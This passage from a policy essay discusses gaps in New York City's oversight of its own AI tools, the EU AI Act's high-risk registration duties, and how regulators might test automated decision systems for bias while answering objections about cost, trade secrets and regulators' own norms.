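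The list remains incomplete. In August 2026 the State Comptroller published a follow-up to a 2023 audit of New York City's own use of AI. His staff found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three earlier recommendations. City & State (2026), a New York news outlet, reported that the city had set up a steering committee and issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, but that its risk assessments were voluntary and the public had no formal way to raise concerns. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city also still lacked requirements for approving AI tools, procedures to ensure data quality, and monitoring for accuracy and bias. So the city had no routine for its own systems comparable to the yearly audits of hiring software that Local Law 144 requires of private employers.

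A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to fill some of these gaps by assessing the city's tools and handling complaints. The law required the city to create it by June 2026. In the summer, City Hall reported that it had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing more about the office's work. If six people shared the 86 listed tools equally, each would have about 14 to assess, in addition to complaints.

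The auditors found that agencies also disagree about what counts as AI. This matters because a register that covers only certain technologies can omit harmful systems. DUO's scoring rule used no machine learning, so an official might well have left it off such a register. A register based on consequences would list any formula or program that helps decide who gets a benefit, a permit or an inspection.

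Developers in the EU who conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk must still enter it in a public database, according to Cooley. The Commission had proposed dropping that duty, but legislators kept it in a simpler form. Researchers will at least be able to see which companies have claimed the exemption.

### Objections to closer checks

Companies' worries about cost are reasonable. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because compliance had proved more burdensome than legislators expected, and the British committee accepts that low-risk systems should face fewer duties. But people wrongly refused a job or loan by a small firm are harmed as much as those refused by a large one, even if the small firm has fewer duties. It would be fairer to move much of the testing to developers, because one set of paired tests can serve hundreds of customers. Small deployers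 could then report a few totals and leave the statistical analysis to someone with enough data. The AI Office can also recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules, so that other companies don't have to pay them.

Developers also fear that inspections will expose trade secrets. Several of the checks avoid this because they need only the system's outputs, which Global Witness obtained by buying adverts. When officials need internal documents, Article 77 binds equality bodies to confidentiality. The Omnibus protects business secrets when other parties see the AI Office's files, but lets the Office disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. However, confidentiality also keeps information from the people affected. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the goal, the groups tested and the size of any gap, none of which would let a competitor copy the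 model.

A harder objection is that regulators will impose their own norms. Officials have to choose which groups to compare, what counts as a good outcome and how large a gap to tolerate, and these are the same kind of choices that developers make. More data cannot remove this problem, and a cross-sector authority could make it worse by applying one idea of normality everywhere, much as a shared model does.

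Using several kinds of test limits the influence of a regulator's own preferences. Paired applications show whether a system treats otherwise identical people alike, so someone who holds the equal-treatment view can accept them. Totals by group can reveal the effects of a rule about career breaks, which matter more on the norm view. Records of real outcomes can show whether the rule predicts good work, as the error view requires. A regulator that ran all three tests and published the results separately would leave less room for its own preferences than one that combined them into a single score.

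Regulators should also have to give reasons that others can dispute. They could keep the test cases secret but publish their targets and methods, so that companies, researchers and affected groups could object before a test becomes routine. The British committee recommends public consultation on which uses of AI to ban. It would be just as useful to consult the public on which gaps to measure, because those choices affect far more systems than a ban.
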